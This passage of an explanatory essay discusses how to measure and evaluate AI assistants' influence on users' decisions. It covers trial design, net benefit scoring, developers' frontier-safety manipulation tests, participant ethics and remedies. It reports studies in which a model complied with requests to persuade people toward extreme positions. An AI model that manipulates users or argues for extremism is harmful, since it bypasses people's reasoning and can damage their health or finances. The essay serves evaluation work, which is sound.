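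A developer can partly solve this problem by first releasing a new version to a random group of users and comparing them with a similar group using the old version. Two groups of 235,000 together make up less than 0.05% of a billion users. The comparison shows whether the new version causes more harm than the old one, but not whether either is worse than no assistant. The developer also needs a way to learn what happened after the chat, such as a follow-up survey. If the developer relies on a classifier, false alarms in both groups will make a real difference harder to detect.

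### By what standard is a shift good?

Suppose a 45-year-old nurse wants to leave her job and put $40,000 of savings into a bakery. She has said for years that she would rather fail at this than never try. A business adviser puts her chance of success at 30% and tells her not to do it. After a long conversation with an assistant, she resigns. The bakery closes 18 months later and the money is gone, but she says she would do it again.

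The conversation harmed her if judged by the adviser's opinion and the measured outcome, but it helped her if judged by her own considered values and her lack of regret.

Expert judgment is practical because a developer can apply it to a test conversation before release. It works best when experts mostly agree and users want roughly the same thing, as when a user asks about a suspicious lump. It works less well when users want different things. The adviser may know more about bakeries than the nurse does, but not how much owning one matters to her.

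Even someone who knew the odds and how much a person values each outcome might not know what that person should do. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who both like a buzzy restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. Each is certain of a table at the mediocre restaurant and has about a 50% chance of one at the buzzy restaurant. One might still try for the better restaurant while the other might not, because they give different weight to what they could gain and lose. An assistant that recommended the same restaurant to both would be wrong for one of them.

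To judge a shift by the user's values, researchers need to record those values before the conversation, since the assistant may change them. They could ask the nurse what chance of success she would need before resigning. If she says 25%, and she accepts the adviser's estimate of 30%, resigning fits her standard. If she had said 60%, the conversation would have led her to ignore that standard. People may answer such questions carelessly, so asking twice, a week apart, would show how stable the answers are.

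Regret is easier to observe, but it doesn't always show whether a decision was bad. The nurse may be defending a choice she can't undo, and someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to regret acting on it. People can also regret a sensible risk only because it turned out badly.

Outcomes also depend partly on luck. The assistant's advice would have been no wiser if the bakery had succeeded. Luck matters much less across 1,000 similar decisions, so outcomes are a better standard for a trial than for a single user. But they may take years to appear, and someone has to decide how to weigh lost savings against a fulfilled wish.

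Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails or happens to benefit them, because it bypasses their ability to reason. On this view, an assistant that frightened a man into a useful medical check would still have wronged him. They contrast this with the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits only manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

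The most workable approach for a developer is probably to use expert judgment where the right action is fairly clear, and thresholds that users stated in advance where the right action depends on what the user wants. The developer can then use regret and outcomes to check whether those judgments were sound.

### Scoring more action against needless action

Where researchers know who should have acted, they can combine the good and bad effects of a shift into one number. Medical researchers use a formula called net benefit to evaluate tests and prediction models:

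net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP (true positives) is the number of people who act when they should, FP (false positives) is the number who act when they don't need to, and n is the total number of people in the study. The threshold probability, t, is how likely the problem must be before acting is worthwhile. In the first section, the threshold was C/(C + B), so t/(1 − t) equals C/B, the cost of a needless action divided by the benefit of a needed one. At a threshold of 5%, 19 needless visits cancel out the benefit of one that catches something serious.

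The third section described advice that raised the share of ill people who see a doctor from 60% to 80%, and the share of healthy people from 20% to 40%. Among 1,000 people with coughs, 100 of them seriously ill, true positives (TP) rise from 60 to 80 and false positives (FP) from 180 to 360. The table also shows what would happen if everyone saw a doctor.

| Threshold | Before the advice | After the advice | Everyone goes |
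|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.015 | −0.010 | −0.125 |

At 5%, the threshold for a woman who considers only her own gains and losses, the advice helps about as much as catching 11 more serious illnesses per 1,000 people with no extra needless visits. At 10%, her threshold when the wait for other patients is also counted, the advice has no net benefit. At 20%, it does more harm than good, and people would do better never to see a doctor about these coughs than to follow it.

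A developer can't determine from the data which row is right, because t expresses how harmful the errors are. The developer should therefore choose t before seeing the results, or report results for a range of values. The formula also applies the same threshold to everyone, which is reasonable for decisions about coughs but not for decisions about bakeries.

### What developers test now

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, includes a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably add harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have become capable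 enough to undermine the earlier assessment. It also sets alert thresholds meant to flag a model before it reaches the critical level.

Google calls the manipulation level exploratory and says it may change substantially. The level covers misuse that could cause large-scale harm, so it fits a fraudster's chatbot better than an ordinary assistant that makes users slightly too bold. The framework has a lower tier for significant but not severe harm from chemical and biological weapons, but no such tier for manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society, which is a good reason to add a lower tier for manipulation too.

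According to King, DeepMind based its manipulation tests for models including Gemini 3 Pro on its trials described earlier. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four risk domains. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has sections on monitoring after launch and independent external testing. A developer could use both methods to look for effects on users.

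In April 2025, OpenAI decided to stop assessing models for persuasion risks before release, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Anthropic studied its own usage records to look for harm after release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on harmful manipulation next to its sections on weapons and cybersecurity.

Outside researchers also test these models. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. This measures propensity, which did not reliably predict efficacy in the DeepMind trials. A model's refusal to argue for extremism is also weak evidence of how it talks to someone who is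 thinking of buying a token.

A system card would be more informative if it reported how a model changed people's choices, compared with both no chat and the previous model. It should also report their beliefs and confidence, and whether they skipped a check they would otherwise have made.

### Testing without harming participants

Researchers can't ethically let people lose their savings to test whether an assistant causes such losses. Akbulut and colleagues describe inducing real harm in an experiment as indefensible, so they used fictitious funds and supplements and kept the stakes small. A Google DeepMind review board chaired by independent academics supervised the study. Afterwards, participants watched a video, read an explanation of what had been false, and had to take a quiz to check that they understood it.

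These protections also limit what the study can show. Someone who stakes £1 on a chatbot's advice might not stake a month's rent. Luettgau and colleagues had a second model block harmful replies during their trial, which protected participants but removed the replies whose effects a developer would most want to know. King writes that the company is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs.

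One safer option is to study helpful shifts directly, such as whether an assistant gets people to attend a screening that doctors already recommend. Researchers can also follow people who were already going to consult an assistant and give a random half of them a version with an added safeguard. This trial adds no risk for participants unless the safeguard backfires. For the most dangerous decisions, participants could advise a fictional person, although the results would then be stated judgments about someone else.

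A debriefing may not fully reverse a shift, so researchers who deliberately mislead people should measure their beliefs and intentions again afterward. Companies also routinely compare product versions by randomly assigning live users to them, and most of those users don't know they are in an experiment. A developer that expects one version to make people take more medical or financial risks should ask users for consent.

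### Which remedies have worked?

Changing an assistant's tone can have unexpected effects. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, neutral replies swayed people more than emphatic ones did. Hedged replies swayed people least, but the AI was always right, so hedging made people less likely to accept the truth.

The evidence for warnings and disclosure is discouraging. Jones and colleagues warned all their participants that the chatbot might be wrong, and many still adopted its wrong answers. Because everyone got the warning, the study can't show whether the warning helped a little. Telling investors that a chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice made no detectable difference. A button for checking health claims failed partly because only half of the people given the option used it.

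Remedies that change the behavior of people or assistants look more promising. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback after each conversation more than halved the share of students who dropped a right answer in favor of a consistently wrong chatbot's, but few real decisions provide such quick feedback. Asking people to decide before they see a machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. In a small test, instructing models to ask questions first stopped them from giving premature home-care advice. An assistant could combine these ideas by prompting the investor to reconsider before he confirms his purchase, asking how likely he thinks the token is to succeed and what he would need to learn to change his mind.

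Such a prompt might also make the woman with the cough put off her appointment. If a warning undid half the effect of the advice in the net benefit table, 70% of ill people and 30% of healthy people would see a doctor. At a threshold of 20%, the warning would raise net benefit from −0.010 to about 0.003. At 5%, it would lower net benefit from 0.061 to 0.056, because the additional missed illnesses would outweigh the needless visits avoided. A developer should therefore test each remedy on both people who should act and people who should wait.
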